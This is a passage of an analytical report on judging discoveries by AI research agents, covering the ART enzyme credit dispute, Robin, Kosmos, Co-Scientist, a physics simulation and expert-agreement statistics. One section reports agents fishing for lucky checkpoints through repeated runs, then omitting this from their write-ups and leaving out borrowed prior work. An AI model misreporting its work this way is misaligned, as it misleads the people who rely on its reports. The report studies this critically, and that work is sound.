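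On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. He made a similar suggestion on X. Scripps News reported that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. The technical paper is more cautious. Yoon and colleagues write that the results suggest a reverse transcriptase directed by a set of distinct RNAs. Anthropic said that nobody knows what ART does.

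The argument that ART could be used for gene editing rests on its resemblance to other systems. Only a handful of known systems share its combination of features, and all of them are programmable, meaning that scientists can choose which DNA they act on. This is a good reason to investigate ART but a weak basis for predicting what it does, because the sample is small. Biologists have also probably studied useful systems more thoroughly than useless ones, which would make the known examples unrepresentative.

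ART also differs from CRISPR in important ways. It has no *cas* genes, which produce CRISPR's cutting proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic's team had not yet shown that the enzyme works.

Outside experts mostly accepted the observation but questioned its importance. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were very interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further. Anthropic released Zhang's comment, so it isn't an independent review, but it is much more restrained than Amodei's suggestion. Engelhart and Zhang don't really contradict each other, since a finding can be intriguing before anyone knows whether it is useful.

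Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* says that ART's likeness to CRISPR is structural and proves nothing about function. The sharpest objection came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that ART was nothing like CRISPR and that these systems were retrons.

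*Systematic prediction of genes functionally associated with bacterial retrons* (Rodríguez Mestre, González-Delgado and colleagues, 2020) defines a retron as a reverse transcriptase next to a gene for non-coding RNA, which is RNA that doesn't carry instructions for a protein. A third of the retrons catalogued at the time had additional genes. An enzyme, some non-coding RNA and a partner protein would therefore be a familiar combination, and the long array would be the unusual part.

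The two descriptions give the short RNAs different roles. In CRISPR, they guide a protein to the DNA it should cut, while in a retron, the enzyme copies the RNA into DNA. The high RNA levels during infection fit either explanation, so more measurements of that kind won't show which is right. A better test would be whether the enzyme copies the array's RNAs into DNA. Even Mestre thinks the retron design could lead to tools that make several genetic edits at once, so ART could be useful even if it disappoints those who hoped for another CRISPR.

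### Who knew about the system first

Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the extra protein as parts of a wider system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The company never claimed that the enzyme itself was new. A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described a retron-type reverse transcriptase in a jumbo phage called MarsHill, along with a non-coding region beside it.

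A few days after the announcement, Mestre said that this finding was already in unpublished work from Copenhagen. Mestre had come across the enzymes in 2022 and nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons". In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent covering the enzymes, with Mestre as a co-inventor. More than a year before Anthropic's announcement, the Copenhagen group had also identified the RNA genes in the array, partly by analysing the same 2022 infection data that Claude later used.

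Others support at least part of this account. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the *New York Times* that many people in the field knew about these systems and had discussed them with Mestre for years. The newspaper also reviewed messages, figures and other material documenting the research. Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any earlier published description.

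Both statements can be true, because they use different standards of novelty. Anthropic judges novelty against the published record, the only standard that an agent searching the literature can apply, while Shipman judges it against what specialists know, including what they have heard from colleagues. In a small field, specialists can know something for years before it is published. A reviewer without those contacts could have searched carefully, found nothing and rated ART as completely new.

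Mestre's claim also makes the observation more credible. Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, so two groups had reported the same pattern in these viruses. Both relied on the 2022 RNA data, so the support is weaker than separate experiments would provide, but nobody in the dispute suggests that the repeats Claude reported don't exist. Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that several groups were working on similar questions.

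### Whether Claude found it by itself

In measuring the ability of AI scientists, how Claude reached a result matters more than who reached it first. An agent that unknowingly rediscovers an unpublished result has shown the same ability as one that finds it first, while one that had seen the result or received strong hints has shown much less.

Mestre's group had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared with it a draft dissertation and details of the jumbotrons. Mestre first worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre acknowledged having no proof. In October, Scripps News carried a CNN report that Mestre now thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had brought more prior knowledge and direction to the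 search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

elDiarioAR goes too far in calling the private drafts the only way Claude could have had this information. The viral DNA was in the database, and anyone who reads the right stretch can see the repeats. According to Yoon and colleagues, the agents' logs show Claude doing exactly that, and they link the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is fairly good evidence that Claude recognised the pattern in the sequence. It is weaker evidence about why an agent looked at that particular stretch, since a model with some memory of the jumbotrons might have been more likely to look there and would still have had to read the DNA.

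The logs also can't show how much the scientists' own knowledge shaped the task. The choice of the five example enzymes could matter a great deal, because the search was easier than it sounds if one was a close relative of the jumbo-phage enzyme. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's report did not include the exact prompts. Publishing them would help, as would repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group began sharing its work. However, an older model might fail simply because it is less capable.

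Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that its lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Finkelstein thinks AI is better at finding something hidden in a large amount of material than at making imaginative breakthroughs. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit, because they were given a broad direction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting. The two views are compatible, since experts chose a promising place to search and an agent recognised something there that nobody had told it to look for.

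OpenAI faced a similar complaint weeks earlier over its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution. A valid proof settles whether a mathematical result is true, so most of the argument is about credit. Biologists can still dispute what a finding means after everyone has agreed about the credit.

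### Robin's drug for macular degeneration

The work of Robin, an agent from the research organisation FutureHouse, raised the different question of whether a result is new if each of its parts was already known. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues described the agent in the 2025 preprint *Robin*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and suggested helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris, which they do less well in the disease. It proposed drugs to test, people ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and suggested the next round.

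One of the early drugs that worked was a ROCK inhibitor. Robin then proposed other ROCK inhibitors, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Retinal support cells grown in a dish took up more material when treated with ripasudil. A follow-up experiment pointed to greater activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that nobody had proposed ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor, for dry macular degeneration. The idea could be called obvious because its parts were familiar. Biologists already suspected that the disease is partly caused by retinal cells failing to clear debris, ROCK inhibitors were common in research on those cells, and scientists had studied these drugs for wet macular degeneration, the other main form. On this view, any specialist who had thought of testing ROCK inhibitors would soon have reached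 ripasudil.

The reply is that ripasudil had been on the market for about a decade without anyone proposing this use. A combination that works often looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. But the lack of an earlier proposal is only modest evidence that the idea was hard to find, because specialists may have thought of it and had no reason or money to pursue it. Whether the idea is new also depends on how narrowly one defines it, since using a specific drug for a specific disease can be new even if using that class of drugs for related diseases is not.

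Asking specialists to rank Robin's candidate drugs before anyone ran the experiments would have been a fairer test of whether ripasudil was an obvious choice. If most had ranked it near the top, the critics would have a strong case.

Neither side's argument changes the cell results, which make ripasudil a candidate treatment but don't show that it helps patients. A drug can improve the uptake of debris in a dish but fail to reach the right cells in the eye, or reach them too late to save any sight.

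### Kosmos and vulnerable neurons

In one finding by Kosmos, the agent whose interpretations experts accepted 58% of the time, the observation is easier to separate from the interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos data on gene activity in the brains of mice of different ages. It reported that the genes for flippases become less active with age in neurons of the entorhinal cortex, a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Flippases keep a certain fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. When the fat reaches the outside, it signals immune cells to eat the cell. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose their flippases, expose the fat and become targets for immune cells.

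The drop in flippase activity appeared again in a second dataset, which supports the observation, but it was smaller. Some shrinkage is normal when an agent picks its most striking result from thousands of genes. For example, if the true effect is one standard error and the agent reports only estimates above two, the reported estimates will average about 2.5 standard errors, while repeat studies with the same sample size will average one. A smaller second effect is therefore expected from a real but modest change, and it is a better estimate of the change's size.

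The replication provides much less evidence about the mechanism, because data on gene activity can't show whether the fat reached the outside of the membrane or whether immune cells ate the neurons. A third dataset of the same kind could confirm the drop again without making the explanation any more certain.

### Co-Scientist and an unpublished answer

José Penadés of Imperial College London and colleagues tested Google's Co-Scientist, the subject of another 2026 *Nature* paper, on a question they had already answered but not published. They had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria, and had concluded that the DNA uses tails taken from different phages to enter different hosts. They gave Co-Scientist the question without the answer, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether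 it had access to his computer, and the company said it didn't.

*New Scientist* later reported that Co-Scientist had received a 2023 paper by the same group that already described these pieces of DNA stealing phage tails. The remaining step was to see that the DNA could take tails from more than one kind of phage. Penadés still valued the result because the system had combined information scattered across published work. In the same article, a specialist in another field was less impressed by the drugs Co-Scientist had suggested for liver scarring, and said their effects on scarring were already well established.

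This case is easier to assess than ART because outsiders can compare what the scientists gave Co-Scientist with what it returned. Co-Scientist made a real inference, but a much smaller one than the comparison between its two days and the scientists' several years suggests.

### The missing failures

These cases show that agents can produce findings that specialists take seriously, but not how often, because companies announce their best results. ART was one of 20 systems shortlisted from about 3,500 candidates, and nearly all of the public argument has been about it. CodeScientist's record is less exciting than any of these discoveries, but it includes the failures, so it gives a success rate of six acceptable claims out of 19.

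Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. Disputes over credit are more newsworthy than modest, undisputed results, so disputes are probably overrepresented among the famous cases.

The expert opinions are selected too. Anthropic released Zhang's praise, journalists chose whom to call, and Mestre has a personal stake in who gets credit for ART. Nobody gave a fixed panel the same evidence and asked each member separately whether the finding was true, new and important. The quotations show which objections specialists can raise, but not how often experts accept such findings or how much they agree with each other.

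## Why interpretation is the hardest part to judge

Outside experts accepted that ART's repeated DNA sequences were real, but argued about what they meant. In the Kosmos evaluation, experts accepted more than 80% of the statements about data and literature but only 57.9% of the interpretations. Interpretation therefore looks like the hardest part of AI research. Agents may make more mistakes when they interpret results than when they calculate or summarise, or experts may find it harder to agree about interpretations than about other statements.

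The claim that agents make more mistakes in interpretation has better support than the claim that experts disagree more about it. Several studies show how often agents' interpretations fail, but the published agreement figures are for related questions, such as whether a criticism matters. The failure rates don't measure agreement, because experts can reject many interpretations without rejecting the same ones.

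### A difference of one percentage point

Mitchener and colleagues print one rejected interpretation, from the report on cooled mice, with the expert's full reasons. Scientists had activated certain neurons in two groups of mice. One group cooled to about 22 °C, while warm housing kept the other at 36 °C. A control group had no activation. Kosmos calculated what share of phosphatidylcholines, which are common lipids in cell membranes, contained polyunsaturated fatty acids. These fatty acids help keep membranes fluid in the cold.

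| Group | Mice | Polyunsaturated share |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 6 | 0.3100 ± 0.0041 |
| Control | 6 | 0.3063 ± 0.0063 |
| Warm | 5 | 0.2999 ± 0.0093 |

Kosmos reported that the cold mice had a significantly higher share than the warm mice, and called the shift "modest yet coherent". It inferred that the brain adapts to cold by changing the mix of lipids in its membranes rather than replacing lipids wholesale. It wrote that the change could preserve the membranes and supply raw material for protective molecules.

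The expert didn't dispute any of the numbers, but objected that nobody could tell whether such a small difference was meaningful without further statistics. The expert also pointed out that the control mice fell between the cold and warm mice. This second objection is strong. The control mice were 0.0037 below the cold mice and 0.0064 above the warm ones, so nearly two-thirds of the difference comes from a low share in the warm mice, while an adaptation to cold should show up mainly in the cold mice.

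Kosmos's choice of comparison is defensible, however. Both the cold and the warm mice had activated neurons, so comparing them isolates the effect of temperature, and an expert accepted another Kosmos interpretation for that reason. If activation lowers the share and cold raises it again, the control mice could easily fall in the middle. But the warm housing alone might have lowered the share, and these three averages can't show which explanation is right.

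The expert's other objections relied on general knowledge of membranes. A membrane has many components, and other changes might cancel this one out. The shift might be too small to protect the membrane at low temperatures. Polyunsaturated fatty acids also differ in how much they contribute to protective molecules, so that part of the claim needed a separate analysis of each type. The expert added that the interpretation could be right if the relevant types had increased, but concluded that there was not enough information.

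When an interpretation lacks enough evidence, an expert could reasonably mark it either "unsure" or "refuted". The form defined "unsure" to include claims "missing key information" and "refuted" to include claims that were not reasonable inferences, and an inference without enough evidence isn't reasonable. The options are easier to separate for a data statement, because an expert who reruns the analysis can reproduce the result, contradict it or get something unclear.

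If this expert had answered "unsure", the researchers might have supplied the breakdown by type of fatty acid and asked again. The same expert, with the same opinions, could then have accepted the statement.

The expert also didn't mention the contrast with wholesale replacement, which may be the claim's weakest part. One measurement of the proportions of lipids in a brain can't show how fast the brain replaces them. A second expert might have rejected the statement for that reason alone.

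### Measuring levels but not rates

The main finding of the same report has a similar weakness. Cells can build nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, from scratch or recycle parts of old ones. In the cold mice, Kosmos found lower levels of several raw materials for recycling and higher levels of finished nucleotides, which is what more recycling would produce. It ruled out the alternative, that cells were building more nucleotides from scratch, because it found no strong correlations between the finished nucleotides and the starting materials for that process.

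Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data can't support such a firm conclusion. The scientists had measured the amount of each substance only once, 30 minutes after activating the neurons. These amounts don't show how active a pathway is, just as the water level in a bath doesn't show how fast the tap is running if the drain is open. To find that out, the scientists would need flux data, which track how quickly material moves through the pathway.

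The correlations were also weak evidence because, with so few mice, Kosmos could easily have missed a moderate relationship. With six mice, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Even with all 17, it has to exceed about 0.48.

The scientists who collected the data had also concluded that recycling increased, and Mitchener and colleagues count the match as a success. The calculations matched extremely well, with nine of Kosmos's top 15 substances also in the original top 15 and almost identical estimated changes. But both analyses used the same measurements, so their agreement doesn't make the explanation more likely to be true. The scientists had written only that recycling "could support" energy conservation.

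An expert using the interpretation form could have missed the problem, because they had to trust the form's summary of the results. If the expert had read there that Kosmos had ruled out building from scratch, a statement that recycling explained the change would have looked reasonable.

### Right results with wrong explanations

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested agents' explanations in a physics simulation, where it is possible to check them. The agents had to tell muons from electrons by the timing of the light that reached a single detector buried in ice. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron. It travels in a straight line, and one short stretch of its track sends a sharp burst of light towards the detector. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One measure that separates them is

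early share = photons arriving within 1 nanosecond of the first / all photons in the event,

which is higher for muons.

Five agents received only the research question. Three had almost the right idea, but counted the photons in the first 20 to 25% of each event's own duration.

| Measure | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 to 25% of the event | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First 20 to 25% of the event | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
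| First nanosecond | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |

All three agents explained the high value for electrons at 10 metres by saying that electrons concentrate their light at the start. The one-nanosecond measure, which Eulig calculated from the same events, shows that muons have the sharper start. The agents' measure gave electrons a higher value because a typical electron event contained 114 photons and a typical muon event 14, and an event with more photons is more likely to include a very late one. If nearly all the photons in an event arrive within 10 nanoseconds and one arrives after 60, the event lasts 60 nanoseconds and its first quarter contains almost all the photons. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the difference disappears.

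Eulig found a correct result with a wrong explanation in four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. The agent explained why its final measure worked in 21 of the 28 runs, and eight of those explanations failed. Only one of the 28 runs had a result that failed when Eulig recalculated it. Because the results and explanations came from the same runs, this comparison is some of the best evidence that agents make more mistakes in explaining results than in calculating them.

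As in the Kosmos evaluation, though, the standards for results and explanations differed. A result only had to hold at the distances the agent presented as evidence. An explanation failed if any of the agent's data contradicted it or if the agent claimed without good support that it applied generally. Eulig coded all the runs alone, and the runs covered a single problem in one simulation. Eulig claims only that the failure exists, not that it is common.

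### What calculations can settle

One proposed reason for mistakes in interpretation is that no calculation can show whether an interpretation is correct, so neither the agent nor the expert has anything to check it against. Another is that several mechanisms can fit the same data. Miao and colleagues saw this when agents with opposite beliefs interpreted similar estimates in opposite ways.

Eulig's experiment shows that a calculation can at least expose some wrong explanations. The proposed check has three steps:

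- Take the agent's explanation and work out what it predicts in a situation that the agent didn't use as evidence.
- Find the answer in the existing data, or run the simulation once more.
- If the prediction fails, send the claim to a person before accepting it.

One Gemini agent argued that arrival times always vary more for electrons than for muons, but its own data showed the opposite at 20 and 25 metres.

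This check caught four of the seven wrong explanations. Eulig caught the other three by calculating the one-nanosecond measure, which requires knowing a correct answer in advance. Eulig designed both checks after identifying the seven cases, so catching all of them doesn't show how well the checks would work on new cases. Passing the checks also doesn't prove an explanation right, because a wrong mechanism can make correct predictions in every situation tested.

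Kosmos could have checked its lipid claim in a similar way. It had a data file on the lipids, so it could probably have examined at least some types of polyunsaturated lipid separately, as the expert wanted. But no analysis of the existing data could have replaced the flux measurements missing for its nucleotide claim. The lack of a decisive calculation is therefore a good explanation for some errors, but in other cases the agent had a useful test and didn't run it.

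### Significance mistaken for importance

One of the developers' explanations for Kosmos's low score is that it confuses statistical significance with scientific value. The lipid example shows how this confusion could lead an expert to reject an inference. Kosmos treated a statistically significant difference as evidence of an adaptation, but the expert doubted that the difference was large enough to matter.

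The statistical significance was also borderline. An ordinary test could find a significant difference only if the ± values in the lipid table are standard deviations. If they are, a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.04, while Welch's version, which doesn't assume that the groups are equally variable, gives about 0.07. The expert had no chance to object to this because the summary presented the difference as significant.

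Kosmos's report on type 2 diabetes has a longer chain of inference. The agent had identified a genetic variant that seems to protect against the disease and might disrupt the binding of 12 regulatory proteins. It searched several databases to see whether any of these proteins targeted any of five nearby genes. It found one significant result, for ATF3, which regulates two of the five genes (p = 0.042). A separate match for ATF3 was not significant (p = 0.31). Unless Kosmos had corrected for the number of tests, one p-value just under 0.05 would be unsurprising with 12 proteins and at least five databases, even if none of the proteins mattered.

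Kosmos nevertheless proposed that ATF3 is part of a pathway by which the variant might protect cells in the pancreas. Mitchener and colleagues say that independent data support this proposal. The evidence they list supports the variant's effect on nearby genes and the role of one of them, SSR1, in diabetes, but it doesn't test whether ATF3 is involved.

This confusion can't be the only cause of mistakes, however. The differences that misled the agents in Eulig's simulation were large, and the agents were right that the differences existed at 10 metres but wrong about the reason.

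### Claims that are too strong

The Kosmos evaluators also complained of overly strong claims, and other agents showed the same fault in a more recent test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the agents' methods with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After adjusting for slower training, they found that Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

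The agents' write-ups gave a better impression of their work than the transcripts did. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

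Both write-ups also explained in detail how the new methods worked, although the mechanisms they described had little effect. They barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the methods. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. An expert who checked each sentence separately could accept them all and still misunderstand what the agent had achieved.

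This is good evidence that strong agents can overstate their work. It is weaker evidence that interpretation is their worst skill, because the agents inflated their results as well as their explanations, had no successful method to explain, and were tested on only one research task. Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, still oversold their contributions. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without mentioning it.

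Strong wording is only part of the problem, so more cautious wording alone would not solve it. Kosmos called the lipid shift modest and wrote only that it "could help" preserve membranes. The expert noticed the caveat and still rejected the claim. In Eulig's simulation, some agents stated that their measure worked only at certain distances, but this didn't make their explanation of why it worked more accurate.

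Caution can also make a paper harder to judge, because readers can't decide whether a conclusion follows if it isn't clear what the conclusion is. In R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, David Africa, one of the graders in the shadow evaluations, says the agent's prose was so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done and found.

Judges can also disagree about when a claim is too strong. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), AI models applied written rules for overclaiming to 186 claims about how neural networks work. Claude Opus 4.5 found overclaiming in 53.5% of cases in the main analysis, but in 41.9% when it ran through an automated procedure with a fixed prompt. Because the judges were AI models, the difference doesn't measure disagreement between experts, but it shows that written rules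 alone may not produce a stable rate, even when the same model applies them.

### Field knowledge and earlier errors

Experts may also reject an interpretation because of unwritten knowledge. The lipid expert was told to use only the report and its summary, but drew on a wider knowledge of membranes to judge whether a shift of one percentage point could matter. Most of that knowledge is in textbooks, but people learn mostly from working in a field how large a shift has to be before colleagues take it seriously.

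AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents in the shadow evaluations dropped promising ideas because of results from poor or artificial data. This is a mistake in interpretation, because a failure on poor data is weak evidence that an idea doesn't work. Researchers who have seen similar failures would know when to try again with better data.

It is hard to test whether unwritten knowledge makes interpretation difficult to judge, because a judge who relies on it can't always show that it is right. An outsider may be unable to tell whether the judge is using good judgement or just favouring their own approach. Recognising the wrong explanations in Eulig's simulation also didn't require unwritten knowledge, since the agents' own data contradicted them.

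Errors in earlier steps are easier to trace. When Kosmos mixed up the values for some of the mice, it reported a spuriously strong correlation between carnosine and the polyunsaturated share. Any mechanism based on this correlation would have been wrong, however good Kosmos's reasoning. In Eulig's simulation, the agents chose an unsuitable time window for their analysis, which led them to three false explanations of the physics.

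Errors like these probably cause many wrong interpretations in finished reports. But they can't explain why interpretations scored low in the Kosmos evaluation, because a sound inference from a false result could still pass there.

### When the agent already has the claim

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that agents are worst at interpretation. It describes an agent, also called Mechanist, that studies how AI models work internally. The researchers gave the agent the main claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code, and asked it to test each claim with its own experiments. Three human experts independently scored every attempt.

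| What the experts scored | Mechanist's average |
|---|---|
| Carrying out the experiment | 92.2% |
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |
| Design of the experiment | 83.3% |

The analysis of results scored 3.2 points higher than experimental design, but it should have scored lowest if interpretation were always an agent's weakest skill. With only 16 papers, a difference of that size could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the gap of about 25 points found for Kosmos.

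But the category covered more than interpretation. The experts also assessed whether the statistics were rigorous, whether the results came from real experiments and whether the agent had invented anything. An agent could earn much of its score by reporting its numbers honestly. Wang and colleagues don't give a separate score for interpretation.

Knowing the claim in advance probably made interpretation easier too. The experts checked whether the agent's interpretation was consistent with the original paper or, if the results differed, whether it plausibly explained the difference. An agent that treated every result as support for the claim would usually have been consistent with the paper. Kosmos had to work out on its own what its results meant, and its judges had no published answer to compare its interpretations with.

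Eulig's experiment allows a more direct test, because the same model worked on the same problem with different amounts of help.

| What Claude Opus 4.6 received | Runs | Found a measure that worked across distances | Correct result, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| The question and a five-step procedure | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two candidate measures and a partly false explanation | 5 | 3 | 1 |
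| The correct measure and the physics behind it | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When the agents had the correct measure, all five used it properly and none justified it with a wrong explanation. Compared with the first row, this suggests that knowing the target helps a great deal. But these agents also received the physics behind the measure, while Mechanist received only a claim, so the table probably overstates how much a claim alone would help.

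None of the five agents in the second row gave a wrong explanation, but four of them chose a simple photon count or a statistical classifier and didn't explain it. Agents can avoid wrong explanations by giving none, so an error rate means little unless researchers also report how many explanations each agent gave. The same procedure also didn't help the two Gemini models, which both gave wrong explanations for correct results.

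A wrong target can mislead an agent. In the third row, all five agents reported that the data contradicted the false part of the explanation. But one of them checked its own explanation less carefully than the researchers'. It then chose a different measure and defended it by claiming that muon light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own figure at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds.

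For the cooled mice, Kosmos was asked to find the specific metabolic adaptations that might explain why cooling protects the brain. That wording also presupposes part of the answer, that such adaptations exist. It gives an agent a reason to describe a small difference in lipids as an adaptation, and doesn't prompt it to report that the difference might mean nothing.

### Whether experts agree about the same interpretation

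Wang and colleagues may already have the data needed to measure how much experts agree. Their three experts independently scored the same 48 attempts, 16 each by Mechanist and two other systems. But they report only how well the human scores matched AI judges' scores, not how well the experts agreed with each other. The clinicians who rated findings by CoDaS, an agent that analyses data from wearable devices, also all rated the same items, but those findings were mostly statistical associations, not explanations.

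The closest published figures come from Kim and colleagues, who had experts judge criticisms in peer reviews. The figures below show agreement on the AI-written criticisms.

| Question | Criticisms judged twice | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Significant? | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Enough evidence? | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |

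By all three measures, experts agreed less about whether an AI's criticism mattered than about whether it was correct. Two experts agreed on whether a criticism mattered 59.3% of the time, which is only modestly better than the roughly 48% that the kappa of 0.22 implies they would have reached by chance. This is the best evidence that experts find it harder to agree about meaning than about facts.

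The pattern doesn't hold for criticisms written by people, where experts agreed more about significance (kappa = 0.34) than about correctness (0.12). The gap between the two questions therefore depends partly on who wrote the criticism, perhaps because AI reviewers' errors are easier to verify. Judging the significance of a criticism also differs somewhat from interpreting a result, since two experts could agree that a mechanism follows from the data but disagree about whether it matters.

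Experts also differ when they interpret human research. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, all three experts agreed on most of the multiple-choice questions, but the published quartiles imply that at least one expert differed on a quarter or more of the questions. When they disagreed about whether a paper met the criteria for a cancer-causing microbe, they had usually interpreted the evidence or the criterion differently without reaching opposite conclusions. This suggests that experts would normally disagree somewhat about AI interpretations, but not that they would disagree more than they do on other judgements. Miao and colleagues' reviewers agreed little about choices of analysis (AC1 of 0.30), so interpretation may not be the question on which experts disagree most.

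The lack of figures on how often experts agree with each other also weakens the evidence that agents make more mistakes in interpretation. Suppose that experts were right in every verdict on Kosmos's other statements, of which they accepted 84%, and that its interpretations were just as good. How often would experts have to misjudge interpretations to accept only 57.9% of them?

| Type of error by experts | Error rate needed | Kappa between two such experts |
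|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally likely | 38% of all interpretations | 0.03 |
| Wrong rejections only | 31% of sound interpretations | 0.26 |

These figures assume that two experts make their errors independently. If errors in both directions were equally likely, the experts would have to be close to guessing, which seems unlikely for specialists. But if they were only too strict, a kappa of 0.26 would be enough, which is higher than the average of 0.17 for journal peer review. The lipid verdict could be such an error, since the expert rejected the statement but allowed that it might turn out to be right. Agents probably do make more mistakes in interpretation, since Eulig found a similar gap by checking explanations against simulated data. But the Kosmos evaluation used only one expert per statement, so it can't show how much of its gap comes from the agent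 and how much from strict judges.

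## Automatic judges and better ways of collecting expert ratings

Having a second expert judge each Kosmos statement would have helped to distinguish the agent's errors from its judges' strictness, but experts' time is scarce. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging criticisms of 82 papers. In contrast, each agent in the experiment by Miao and colleagues needed about 15 minutes and $1.68 to analyse a dataset. Developers training an agent may want a score for every attempt, which no panel of experts could supply. Many therefore use an automatic judge, which is a language model or formula that scores research in place of a human expert.

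Some organisers use automatic judges as a first filter. At the Agents4Science conference in October 2025, AI reviewers cut 315 AI-written submissions to 80, and people then helped to choose the final 48, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. This saves reading time, but if the AI reviewers reject a good paper, the people making the final choice never consider it. Experts could estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the 235 rejected papers.

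### How closely automatic judges match experts

Bao and colleagues surveyed scientists who rated AI-generated hypotheses about their own papers. To test automatic judges, they gave three language models the same instructions and nine-point scale, then compared the models' ratings with the scientists'. The best judge was a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the literature before it answers. But no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability of being true.

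The models scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

A correlation of 0.35 between a judge's scores and a scientist's ratings is weak but not useless. If an agent proposes 100 hypotheses and the scores follow a bell curve, the hypothesis the judge scores highest will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the judge's mean score. A scientist would on average rate it 0.35 × 2.5, or about 0.9, standard deviations above the scientist's own mean. The chosen hypothesis is therefore better on average than one picked at random, but the judge greatly overestimates how good it is.

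Bao and colleagues also tested judges on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. The judge had to put them in the same order as the scientist. One of the judges was a model that Bao and colleagues had trained on other scientists' ratings, starting from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. It gives each hypothesis a score, and the training assumes that

chance that a scientist prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

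where a and b are the two scores. They also adjusted the training so that a large gap between a scientist's ratings called for a large gap between the model's scores.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing model of human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
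| o4-mini with literature search | 43% | 41% | 55% |

o4-mini often gave both hypotheses nearly the same score, and a tie can't match the scientist's order, so the figures below 50% probably don't mean that it did worse than chance.

The trained model shows that scientists' ratings contain patterns that software can learn. Bao and colleagues also say that the model exceeds the consistency of human peer reviewers, who put pairs of conference papers in the same order 61.0% of the time. That comparison is weak because the two tasks were so different. Bao and colleagues tested the model on pairs in which the same scientist had rated both hypotheses, and they removed the ties. Nobody has measured how often a second scientist would have agreed with the first about these hypotheses.

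Miao and colleagues used an AI reviewer to decide which of their agents' analyses had serious errors. Its verdict matched that of the majority of three human reviewers on 28 of 40 analyses (70%). A program that passed every analysis would have matched the majority on 31. The published AC1 of 0.52 implies roughly the following split.

| | Human majority: pass | Human majority: fail |
|---|---|---|
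| AI reviewer: pass | 24 | 5 |
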